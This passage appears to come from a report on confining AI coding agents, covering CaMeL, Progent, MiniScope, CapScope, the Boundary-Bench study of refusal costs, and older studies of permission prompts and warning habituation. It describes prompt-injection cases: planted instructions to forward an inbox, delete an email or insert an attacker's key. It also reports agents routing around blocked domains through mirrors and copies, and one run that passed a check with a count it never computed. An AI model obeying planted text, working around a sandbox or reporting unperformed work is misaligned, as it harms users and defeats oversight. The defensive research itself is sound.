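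A typical program opens everything it needs, enters capability mode, and only then touches data that might be hostile. Watson and colleagues converted several existing programs, including tcpdump, which displays network traffic, and the Chromium browser, which needed only about 100 lines of new code. The part of tcpdump that turns numerical addresses into names doesn't read its configuration file until it is first used, and by then the program could no longer open files. A programmer can fix this by having tcpdump read the file earlier or by leaving the name lookups to a helper outside the sandbox. But even though tcpdump is a fixed program with few needs, this need was discovered only when somebody ran it.

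### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides an agent's work between two models. One model reads the user's request but none of the untrusted content, and writes a short program for the task. The other reads the untrusted content and extracts values from it, such as an email address, but has no tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, and text planted in the untrusted content can change an extracted value but can't add a step to the program.

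An attacker may only need to change a value. If a user asks the agent to send a report to a colleague whose address is in the meeting notes, anyone who can edit the notes can substitute another address. CaMeL therefore attaches tags, which it calls capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which could require that the recipient have permission to read the report. Capabilities thus permit particular data to go to particular places. The system's developers set the policies, and Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of permission systems, that CaMeL does not yet let individual users set their own.

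CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while attackers plant instructions. The same agent without a defence completed 84%. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. It would probably suit programming less well than office work, because the planning model has to write its program before anyone has read the error message, which determines the next step in the developer's example.

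### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop and puts a more detailed allowlist around it. Its rules cover a tool's arguments as well as its name. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A model drafts the list from the user's request before the agent has read anything else, and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

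A model that has read planted text may propose a dangerous change, so Progent sorts the changes with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current policy $P$ allows, the proposed policy $P'$ is a narrowing when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

The solver checks whether $P'$ would allow any call that $P$ would not. If there is no such call, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion, and it takes effect only with approval from a person or a rule set up beforehand.

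Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent needs three more tools, and adding them expands the policy. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and limiting messages to that name narrows the policy. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model is deceived and proposes to allow outgoing email, that would also expand the policy.

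The solver can't distinguish the two expansions, since both add permissions and both originate in an email, so the approver has to. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, which would keep the number of approvals low. But those agents had a modest set of well-defined tools, and a programming task that uses the shell might need many more approvals.

Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the reduction came from the policies that the model drafted. The first draft alone, without later changes, lowered the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The rate fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first draft and every expansion, though the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow, for example,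 payments to any recipient. Task success stayed about the same or fell slightly, depending on the model. Progent also uses extra tokens, because a model considers after each tool call whether the policy should change.

### MiniScope

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, take the drafting of permissions away from the model. They work with online services such as Gmail and Slack, which already divide their functions into scopes. A scope is a permission, such as "read the calendar", that lets an app use a fixed set of the service's functions. MiniScope starts the agent with no scopes. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and MiniScope works out the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

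$$\text{minimise} \sum_{v} \text{cost}(v)\, x_v$$

Here $x_v$ is 1 if scope $v$ is in the set and 0 if it isn't, and every planned call must fall under at least one chosen scope. A scope's weight is the number of functions it opens. Suppose the agent needs to read a calendar's settings and its events. One scope covers the settings and opens 2 functions, another covers the events and opens 5, and a third covers both but opens 12. MiniScope would choose the first two, since their total weight is 7.

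MiniScope asks the user to approve any scopes that the agent does not yet have. It keeps the user's credentials, so the agent never has them, and adds them to a call only after checking that an approved scope covers the call.

The calculation is more reliable than asking a model for the smallest set. Commercial models found it for 70% to 83% of requests and open models for 20% to 34%. However, the smallest set may not be unique. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss this. If two scopes both permit a call and each also permits something the other doesn't, neither is strictly smaller. Choosing the scope with fewer functions resolves this, but it counts a function that reads a time zone the same as one that deletes a calendar.

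Zhu and colleagues argue that MiniScope leaves ordinary tasks undisturbed, and they measured a delay of at most 7%. Confirming requests burdens users more than the delay does. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. A language model generated the requests in the evaluation, so the figures for real users could be quite different.

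In one of MiniScope's examples, a user asks the agent to answer an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope's confirmation prompt asks the user to grant full access to Gmail, for both sending and deleting. She refuses, which prevents the deletion but also leaves the email unanswered. A user who wants her reply sent therefore has a reason to agree.

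### Different permissions for different agents

*Authority Is Not a String* introduces CapScope, the system that comes closest to the developer's situation because it confines coding agents. CapScope uses attenuation, an idea from capability theory that means passing on less authority than one has. Before anything reads the project's files, a model uses the user's request and the file names to predict which permissions the whole task will need, and the task can't exceed those permissions. The main agent then delegates parts of the job to other agents and gives each only some of the permissions.

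In the paper's example, one agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker makes the tests print an official-looking message saying that a security key has changed and supplying a new one to put in a source file. The new key belongs to the attacker. The agent that runs the tests reads the message and may well believe it, but it has no permission to edit the source. A single allowlist for the whole task would have to let both agents edit source files, because the repair requires it.

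The paper reports 300 runs on five small Python repairs. The attack succeeded in 47 of 75 runs with no controls and in 46 of 75 with a blocklist of well-known dangers, which supports the earlier point that a blocklist catches little. It succeeded in 33 runs with an allowlist written for the task and in 3 with CapScope. Agents completed 68 of the 75 repairs with either CapScope or the task-specific allowlist, compared with 72 without controls. However, the average run took 316 seconds with CapScope, up from 145 without controls, partly because blocked agents kept trying.

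This is good evidence that it helps to separate the agent that reads untrusted text from the agent that can change things. The evidence is limited for ordinary programming, because all the runs used one small model and the bugs were the kind a one-line edit fixes.

### Which of these are capability systems

| | What the program supplies when it acts | What settles whether the action goes ahead | A true capability system? |
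|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | A descriptor it already has | The rights attached to the descriptor | Yes |
| CaMeL | A tool call whose values carry tags | A policy about the tags | Partly: the tags travel with the data but do not give access to a resource |
| Progent | A tool's name and arguments | Rules about names and arguments | No |
| MiniScope | A tool call and a session token | The scopes approved for that session | No |
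| CapScope | A path or command, as text | The permissions of the agent that asked | No |

By this test, only Capsicum is a capability system in the full sense. Progent and MiniScope are finer-grained policies, and *Authority Is Not a String* says that CapScope checks requests against a table and doesn't give the model real capabilities. The term is also confusing because agent developers often use "capability" for any tool an agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let developers choose an agent's tools but don't authorise individual calls by default.

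One practical reason to prefer policies is that they can be added in front of existing tools without rebuilding them. These tools take names, such as paths, commands and addresses, and models are good at writing names. But the designers then face the same matching problems as the makers of Claude Code and Codex. In CapScope, for example, an agent can use ordinary search commands to look at files outside the area it may read. *Authority Is Not a String* recommends adding a sandbox to prevent this.

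### One package from one registry

A true capability would change the developer's exception considerably. Suppose a download program outside the sandbox has network access and can create a handle for a single operation, fetching the missing package from its maintainer's registry. The sandboxed installer receives this handle and has no other route to the network. To use it, the installer sends only the command "fetch", with no host, path or data, because the download program fills in the address.

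Unlike an allowlist entry for the maintainer's domain, the handle doesn't let the installer, or any script the package runs during installation, download other packages or upload the developer's files. It also no longer matters that the proxy can't see inside encrypted traffic, since the download program makes the request. The handle disappears when the installer finishes. Wang and Zheng give installation as an example of a step that needs network access, while the tests that follow should not have it.

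If the package depends on other packages, the developer must either grant a handle for each or let the original handle cover them all, which lets the package's maintainer decide how far it extends. The handle also can't make the package safe, because once the tests load the package, its code runs with whatever permissions the tests have.

The harder problem is who picks the package. If the developer knew which one she needed, she could choose it from a menu, and that choice would grant the agent access, as with the file picker. But she learned about the missing package from the agent, which may have taken the name and the registry from an error message or from a page that an attacker wrote. If she accepts the agent's suggestion, she is answering a permission prompt, though one with much less at stake. If the suggested package is malicious, the capability will still let the agent fetch it,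 while blocking other packages.

### Needs that emerge during the work

Capabilities and fine-grained policies remove authority that a task doesn't need, and the CapScope and Progent experiments suggest that this stops many attacks while only slightly reducing the number of tasks agents complete. It also seems unwise to give an agent broad permissions and trust it to use only the ones it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

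But like any system that enforces least privilege, these depend on somebody knowing what the task needs. Ji and colleagues define an agent's excess of privilege as any action outside the smallest set that would fulfil the user's request, and concede that this set is often unknown in advance. CapScope has to predict it from a request and some file names. In two of its seven failed repairs, it left out permission to edit the source file containing the bug. That is a low rate, but the tasks were short and none of them involved a new package. The developer's agent discovered that it needed one only by running the test.

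Prediction is even harder when the request is in ordinary language. A click in a file picker designates one file, but "fix the failing test" specifies a result without saying how to achieve it. In practice, a model usually translates the request into permissions, and the software can enforce them exactly even when they are wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this translation can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

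When the prediction is too narrow, the agent has to ask for more. CapScope's design then lets the user approve one additional permission, although the experiment left this out. Progent and MiniScope work similarly. Users of these systems still receive requests for exceptions, but each exception can be much smaller than a whole domain or an unrestricted command, so a careless "yes" grants less access. With smaller exceptions, however, the agent has to ask again sooner, and a developer who has approved four packages one by one may well decide to approve the whole registry.

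## What refusals cost and where requests for exceptions come from

An allowlist written before the work begins will have gaps, and they usually show up soon. Wang and Zheng note that during a single task an agent may install packages, run tests and download files dozens of times a minute. Whether the user then grants an exception depends largely on how much trouble the refusal causes and for whom.

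### Boundary-Bench

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the cost for coding agents with a tool they call Boundary-Bench. They took the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a standard set of command-line jobs such as compiling a program or setting up a web server, and gave them to twelve pairs of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model as an agent. For example, Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and most of OpenAI's competitors' open models ran in a harness called Terminus-2. Each pair attempted each task three times at each of three levels:

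- Control: the agent runs as root, the administrator account that can change anything on the machine, and has free use of the network.
- Non-root: the agent runs as an ordinary user, with the network and files still open.
- Strictest: the agent is an ordinary user with further limits on its privileges. It can write only to a few working folders and can reach only 205 listed domains.

The researchers adapted the domain list from the default for the web version of Claude Code and added no domains for particular tasks. The list covers the main package registries, code hosts and cloud services. The standard solutions to 36 of the tasks use the network. Together they contact 30 domains, 21 of which were not on the list.

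Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, and they had nobody to ask for an exception. A blocked domain returned an error. Because every refusal was final, the results show the losses that exceptions would prevent.

At the strictest level, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all twelve pairs, and the cost of running them rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but by far the largest rise in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, while its cost rose by only 21.4%.

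All the researchers work for Accomplish AI, the company that paid for the runs. They have published the code, so others can repeat the test. Small differences between models mean little, because there were only three runs per task at each level and these figures have no confidence intervals. The test also measures only the downsides of the restrictions, not how many attacks they would stop.

### How much of the loss comes from the domain list

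Most of the 18.3-point drop in success came before there was any domain list. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, solved 71.9% of tasks as root, 56.6% as an ordinary user and 53.9% at the strictest level. The other pairs show the same pattern. On average, success fell by 12.3 points when the agents lost root access and by only 2.0 more at the strictest level. Four of the twelve pairs did slightly better at the strictest level than at the middle one, so the effect of the last step is hard to tell apart from chance variation between runs. Cost rose by an average of 28% without root and 41% at the strictest level, which suggests that the last step raised cost relatively more than it raised failures.

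Even the 2.0-point loss isn't due to the domain list alone, because the last step also restricts files and privileges. But the domain list's share of the loss might have been larger if the researchers had introduced the list first, because an agent that has already failed a task for lack of root access can't fail it again over a blocked domain.

Losing root access matters so much because many of the standard solutions install software for the whole machine. On a developer's own computer, the agent often doesn't have root access anyway. Wang and Zheng note that developer accounts rarely have unrestricted use of sudo, the command that lets an ordinary user run commands as root. Much of the measured loss is therefore relative to a level of access that many agents never had.

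Seven tasks became impossible at the strictest level. Six of them require the agent to write somewhere that the policy makes read-only, such as a system folder for installed programs. The domain list alone ruled out the seventh, which asks for a count of the tokens in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. The researchers showed that each of the other 82 tasks has a permitted solution. The standard solution still worked for 50 of these, and the researchers wrote new solutions for the remaining 32. The domain list blocked the standard solution for 17 of those 32 tasks, and was the only obstacle for 6 of the 17.

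The list of 205 domains thus rarely made a task impossible, partly because it is loose. It includes github.com and every address under amazonaws.com, Amazon's cloud domain, where anyone can rent space. When downloads were blocked, Davidovich and colleagues several times found copies of the files on those two services. A tighter list would presumably close some of these routes and hinder more tasks, but they tested only one list.

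The effect also varied widely between tasks. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Five tasks accounted for about half of all recorded refusals, while more than half of the tasks had five or fewer refusals across all their runs. A user could easily complete several tasks without noticing her allowlist and then meet a long series of refusals in the next one.

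### What agents do after a refusal

Davidovich and colleagues sorted the runs on the 82 solvable tasks by how they ended:

| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The agents hardly ever gave up. They kept working until they ran out of time or produced something that failed the task's checks. The step that introduced the domain list led to more timeouts but no more wrong solutions. The researchers identified runs that "stopped early" by their short duration, so this category only approximates giving up.

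The simplest response to a refusal is to retry. At the strictest level, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records included at least one refusal. About nine in ten refused actions were attempts to reach a blocked domain. Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 of them, and the highest count was 171. The researchers estimate that 62% of network refusals were for destinations the proxy had already blocked in the same run. Many of these repeats may have come from package installers, which retry automatically, rather than from the model. The agents never retried after errors for a read-only file system or missing permissions. An error for blocked domains that made it equally clear that retrying is pointless might therefore save time.

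A retry mostly just delays the user, but finding another route takes more work. One task requires a statistics package for the language R, and in 31 of 36 runs the proxy refused a request to R's main package servers. The agents then tried one mirror after another until they found the package in a permitted repository meant for operating-system software.

To see where the extra cost came from, Davidovich and colleagues ran Luna 100 times on each of two tasks at the strictest level and read all 200 records. They attributed the increase almost entirely to workarounds, in which the agent rebuilt its tools from source code or looked for substitute data. The median cost nearly tripled when the task was building a compiler, where the success rate stayed at 84%, and tripled when it was training an image classifier, where success fell from 90% to 29%. A user who got a working compiler might notice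 the refusals only on her bill.

A workaround can also create work for the user later. In the R task, the agents nearly always computed the right estimates, but each had installed the package in a folder that only its own script was set up to use, so every check that opened a new R session failed. A user would probably discover this when she tried to repeat the analysis.

Some workarounds are less safe than the action they replace. When the proxy blocked Hugging Face, the researchers solved one task by using copies of a model's files from GitHub, after making sure they were identical to the originals. If an agent skipped this check, the refusal would have led it to trust an unknown uploader instead of the official source.

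Wrong solutions may be the worst outcome for the user, because she first has to notice that they are wrong. In the impossible task about the dataset, 13 runs passed by submitting the correct count, 79586. In the one run that the researchers describe in detail, the agent had never obtained the data. The model may have memorised the number in training, but the researchers could not establish this. The automatic check covered only the number, and a user might check nothing else either. If the model had not seen the dataset before, she could receive an invented figure that looked just as plausible.

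An agent that meets a refusal can also ask the user for an exception. Answering takes her a few seconds, while the alternatives are a longer wait, a larger bill or a result that she needs to check. An agent that asks promptly is more useful to her than one that spends an hour on a workaround. So requests would be frequent even if the agent were perfectly honest and competent and nobody attacked it.

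### The compliance budget

Each request also takes effort from the user, who has to read it, work out why the agent made it and decide whether to approve it. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, argue that people can put only limited effort into security. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits to the employee, actual or anticipated, and what she believed the organisation stood to gain or lose. The researchers compare an employee's willingness to comply to a financial budget. Each demand uses up part of it, and she stops complying when it runs out.

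Sasse, one of the three, writes in the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that the cost employees perceive matters more than the measurable cost, and that it accumulates over tasks. A developer's reaction to an agent's request may therefore depend on what other security tasks she has had to do that day, such as logging in repeatedly or changing a password. Sasse also lists failed work, delay and having to start again among the costs to the user, and refusing an agent's action can cause all of these.

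Sasse also describes how employees avoid security demands they find excessive. Some used mouse-jiggling devices to stop the screen from locking, and others copied access-controlled documents and emailed them. A Claude Code user can avoid the effort more easily by approving whatever the agent asks for, saving a broad rule, or switching to the mode that skips the prompts. She may be entitled to change the rule, whereas the employees had to break one, so if the theory is right, she should give in sooner than they did.

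This differs from habituation, in which users pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. A habituated user approves a request because she no longer reads it, whereas a user whose budget has run out may read it, understand the risk and approve it anyway. Clearer wording might help with habituation but would do little for a user whose budget has run out.

The evidence for the budget is modest. Seventeen interviews can show that employees explain their behaviour in these terms, but not how much effort they are willing to make, or whether the effort of meeting one demand makes them less likely to comply with the next. Testing that would require varying the number of demands and observing what people do. Sasse's slides mention laboratory studies, then under way, that measured perceived effort and disruption.

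The same group later turned to larger surveys. *Productive Security* (Beautement, Becker and colleagues) describes a method that presents employees with realistic scenarios based on earlier interviews. *Measuring the Success of Context-Aware Security Behaviour Surveys* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse) assesses such surveys in two large organisations, with scenarios about conflicts between security and productive work. Both projects treat that conflict as a normal part of office life, but neither directly tests whether people have a limited budget. They also concern employees and company policies, so applying the idea to people who supervise AI agents is an extrapolation.

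### Why the pressure runs towards exceptions

A user can be rational in granting exceptions. Dark Reading's *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons* reports an example from Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim needs 10 hours to clean up, the average loss is 0.1 hours, or 360 seconds, per user per year, which is just under one second a day. Advice that would prevent the attack saves users time only if following it takes less time than that. Herley argues that following security advice usually takes much longer, and that users spend that time continually while few ever become victims.

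The same reasoning applies to a single exception. Let $c$ be what a refusal costs the user, $h$ the harm if the exception turns out badly, and $p$ the probability that it does. Refusing is worthwhile when

$$p \times h > c.$$

Suppose that refusing to download a missing package would take 10 minutes of the developer's time, and that a malicious package would take 10 hours of it. If she counts only her own time, she should refuse only if the chance of harm is above 1 in 60. Few package maintainers are that dangerous, so she should usually allow the download. But suppose a malicious package would also take 990 hours of other people's time, because it steals her customers' passwords. Counting everybody's time, she should refuse if the chance is above 1 in 6,000. An exception with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm would then save her time on average but increase the total time lost. Herley's example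 also leaves out other people's losses, since it counts only the time that victims spend cleaning up after attacks on themselves.

The developer also knows $c$ much better than $p$ or $h$. She can see the refused download and guess how long it will hold her up. A deadline makes the delay worse without changing the risk. She learns little about $p$ from experience, because harm is rare and she may not trace it back to the exception that allowed it. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, she has a 95% chance of granting fifty exceptions without any harm, so a harmless run of fifty would barely help her distinguish that chance from 1 in 100,000.

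A company's security staff face different incentives. They may have to answer for an attack, but they don't lose an afternoon when an agent can't install something. One of Sasse's slides quotes Herley's complaint that "Security people value users' time at zero." They may therefore write lists that are too restrictive, and the employees who use the agents then ask them for exceptions. The staff hear about each blocked task but rarely about an attack that the list prevented, so they also feel some pressure to grant exceptions. A developer who writes her own list benefits from every exception and is the only person who could refuse it.

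### When a refusal leads to a better route

Sometimes a refusal shows that the agent didn't need what it asked for. Several standard solutions in Boundary-Bench begin by installing software they don't need. One task is to rewrite an old program in COBOL, a business programming language, and its standard solution downloads a COBOL compiler that is already on the machine and that the task's checks never use. The standard solutions to two tasks about DNA install a pair of biology tools only to print diagnostic information. For all three tasks, Davidovich and colleagues wrote a solution that skips the installation and still passes, so an exception would have let the agent download software from another domain unnecessarily.

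The agents' own runs contain similar cases. The researchers had complete records for 49 of the 50 tasks whose standard solution works under the strictest policy. In 14.4% of the runs on those tasks, the software refused at least one action. The agents solved the task in 59.1% of these runs, compared with 80.5% of the runs without a refusal. This suggests that agents don't always find the permitted route, even when it is straightforward. It doesn't prove that the refusals caused the failures, since an agent that is already struggling may try more actions.

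A refusal can also lead an agent to a source that the list's author has already accepted, as it did when the agents found the R package in the operating-system repository. The developer's missing package might likewise be available from a registry on her list, or the test might need only a small function that the agent could write itself. She could tell the agent to look for such alternatives before she decides. That would take some time, and if the agent finds none, she will face the same request again a few minutes later.

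## What earlier research found about permission prompts and warnings

If the agent finds no alternative source for the package, the developer sees a permission prompt. Phones, operating systems and web browsers showed people similar prompts long before AI agents existed, and researchers have measured how people respond. Users click through some prompts almost every time, but they heed others far more often than not.

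### Android's list at installation

Early versions of Android asked for all of an app's permissions at once, on the last screen before installation. The user could accept the whole list or go without the app. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people noticed this list, understood it and acted on it. They surveyed 308 Android users online, then met 25 others in a coffee shop and watched them install apps on their own phones.

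In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People may exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers checked this in the coffee shop. They asked participants to install a coupon-finding app, without mentioning security, and then asked what had been on the permissions screen. Of 24 participants, 4 had looked at the screen, 10 had not looked but knew that it listed permissions, and 10 had no idea. Four in 24 is also about 17%, though with so few people the true share could be from 5% to 37%.

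Three of the ten participants who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning. One participant had worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped caring.

Few people understood Android's permissions. Only 8 of 302 respondents correctly answered three multiple-choice questions about them. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Android's wording caused some of the mistakes. It listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought the permission let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app place calls.

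In the interviews, only 9 of 25 people correctly said whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. To rule this out, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for sending texts and notice that it isn't on the app's list. Anyone who reads an agent's allowlist to find out what the agent can't do has a similar problem.

In the survey, 57% claimed to have decided against an app because of its permissions, but only 5 of the 25 people interviewed could give details of such a decision. Felt and colleagues still didn't consider the list a complete failure. About a fifth of those interviewed were aware of permissions and understood them fairly well, and such people could warn others in app reviews. Six participants had already learned about permissions from reviews or news articles.

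### What people would have refused

People can accept a list of permissions and still dislike some of what's on it. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged every time an app used a permission, 27 million times in all. In three quarters of these, the user had no sign that the app was running. For example, while one participant was playing Solitaire, Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where a phone is.

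The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app made a sensitive request. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants these screenshots, told them what the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants wanted to block 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 wanted to block at least one. For about half of the requests they wanted to block, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. For about a third, they considered the data private whether or not the app needed it.

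These participants were answering a hypothetical question, so those who said "block" did not have to use an app that stopped working. Wijesekera and colleagues cite an earlier system, AppFence, which withheld data from apps or gave them fake data, and broke a third of the apps its designers tested. People would probably refuse less often if they had to deal with broken apps as a result.

The study also shows why it is hard to decide when to ask for permission. Apps obtained a user's location, text messages or browsing history, or sent a text, about 5,100 times a day, or once every 17 seconds. Nobody would answer that many prompts. iPhones, and Android phones from 2015, prompted users only the first time an app requested a given kind of data. Wijesekera and colleagues object that the first request may be reasonable when later ones aren't. For example, someone who lets a map app use her location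 while she looks for a street also lets it check her location at night with the screen off.

### User Account Control in Windows

Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) with Windows Vista. Most home users had administrator accounts, so any program they ran could change the whole system without their knowledge. UAC showed a prompt before each of these changes, such as installing a program. It dimmed the screen and put the prompt on a separate desktop so that malicious software could not imitate the prompt or click "yes".

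Fathi (2008), the vice president in charge of the core of Windows, published Microsoft's own figures in *User Account Control*. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in Vista and 91% after its first service pack, a large update. Fathi was concerned that they were answering out of habit.

However, an approval rate can't show this on its own. Suppose a share $q$ of requests are bad, and the user refuses bad requests with probability $d$ and good ones with probability $f$. Then

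$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - qd - (1-q)f.$$

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a user judges permission requests. If 11% of requests are bad and the user refuses exactly those, she approves 89%. If 1% are bad and she refuses 11% of all requests at random, she also approves 89%, but she lets through most of the bad ones. The approval rate for Claude Code's prompts has the same limitation.

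Another of Fathi's figures is better evidence of inattention. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a UAC prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one at all. With new designs that named the verified publisher and the file's origin, 83% could explain the prompt. Fathi doesn't say how many people took part in either test. Microsoft also had an interest in showing that its next version would be better, though it had less reason to exaggerate how badly the old prompts worked.

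In the first months after Windows Vista's release, half of all sessions included at least one User Account Control (UAC) prompt. A session lasted until the user logged off or 24 hours had passed. Windows caused about 40% of the prompts. Someone who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often had to answer the browser's warning and then a UAC prompt about the same program.

Still, prompts can be useful even if users approve them without reading. Software companies had been writing programs that needlessly required administrator rights, and UAC made this visible and annoying. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, and the share of sessions with a prompt fell to a third. Fathi attributes the drop in sessions with prompts partly to users installing less software as their computers got older.

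Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* (2009) describes four levels of notification in Windows 7. By default, Windows still prompted users when a program tried to change the system, but no longer when they changed Windows settings themselves. Computerworld reported Microsoft's claim that users would see 29% fewer prompts.

This created a new problem, because UAC's own settings could also be changed without a prompt. Several readers of Microsoft's announcement asked how Windows would tell a user's clicks from clicks simulated by a program. Prince (2009) reported in eWEEK that Microsoft at first resisted adding another prompt, then agreed to show one whenever somebody tried to change UAC's settings.

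### Browser warnings that people heed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) provides the best evidence that people don't always click through warnings. It used data that Firefox and Chrome sent back to their makers on over 25 million warnings that people saw during ordinary browsing. Felt had moved to Google, which makes Chrome.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
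|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing | 10% | 25% |
| Problem with an encrypted connection (SSL) | 33% | 70% |

A browser shows a malware or phishing warning when it suspects that a site spreads malicious software or steals passwords, and an SSL warning when it can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right site. Users turned back at three quarters or more of the malware and phishing warnings, and at two thirds of Firefox's SSL warnings. Akhawe and Felt conclude that security warnings "can be effective in practice".

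The study's size and natural setting make its findings hard to dismiss. Participants in a laboratory may assume that the researchers won't let anything bad happen to them, but these people were on their own computers. However, the figures count warnings rather than people, so someone who sees many warnings has more influence on the result. The figures also can't show whether a particular decision was correct. Someone who clicks through an SSL warning on her own company's badly configured website may know that it's a false alarm.

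The 70% figure for Chrome's SSL warnings, which Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* also highlights, suggests that warning design matters or that the two browsers attract different users. TechCentral.ie's *Study finds Internet users actually heed browser warnings* mentions two possible reasons for the difference. Chrome let users continue with one click while Firefox required three, and Firefox's warning was sterner, with a picture of a policeman. The number of clicks may not be the explanation, however, because *Usable Security Warnings*, a set of university lecture slides on this research, reports that extra clicks made little difference. The slides also report that people with technical backgrounds clicked through more often, which is not encouraging for the supervision of coding agents.

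### How habituation works

Habituation happens without any decision to stop paying attention. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it with a theory from psychology:

1. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it.
2. When something similar appears, the brain compares it with the model, automatically and unconsciously.
3. If the two match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to what is on the screen. If they don't match, attention returns.
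4. The model fades when the person hasn't seen the warning for a while, so some attention recovers.

People start paying less attention to a repeated warning almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure participants' brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time participants saw a warning, and fell further after that.

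Vance and colleagues followed 15 people for a working week to see whether a night's rest would undo this. Each day, participants lay in a scanner and saw 260 images for three seconds each, while a camera tracked their eyes. The images included 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed, each shown four times a day. The changing warnings might have a symbol, a red background, or an animation that made them jiggle or grow.

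The researchers counted fixations, the brief moments when the eye rests on one spot. The average fell about 19%, from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition of a warning reduced the count by about 0.25, or about 0.75 over three repetitions. Participants regained about 0.37 overnight, roughly half of that loss, so they started each day a little less attentive than the day before. In the brain scans, the recovery was no longer statistically significant by the fifth day.

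Participants habituated more slowly to the warnings that changed, but their responses to these warnings did not recover any better overnight. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) had found a similar advantage for warnings that change in a brain-imaging test with 25 people. They found it again with 80 people who used their own computers, taking mouse movements as a sign of attention.

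Brain scans and eye movements can't establish that habituation to security warnings leads to worse decisions. A person may glance at a familiar warning and still obey it, and nobody sees 160 warnings in half an hour outside an experiment.

### Three weeks in an app store

To test decisions, Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to use it on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Each day, a student chose three of ten unfamiliar apps to install and rank. The store showed each app's permissions before installation. The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked for any of four risky permissions, such as "Delete your photos" or "Sell your web-browsing data", and made them pass a quiz on this rule. Students who broke it too often could lose their course credit. The students also believed that the store was unconnected to the researchers, so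 the danger seemed real.

The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.74 permission warnings a day, about a third of which included a risky permission. For 55 of them the warning always looked the same, and for the other 47 it changed each time. Both groups at first rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students whose warnings changed rejected 76%, while the others rejected 55%.

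The decline was gradual. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a student who saw the unchanging warning would reject a risky app after $n$ warnings were roughly

$$8 \times 0.973^{\,n}.$$

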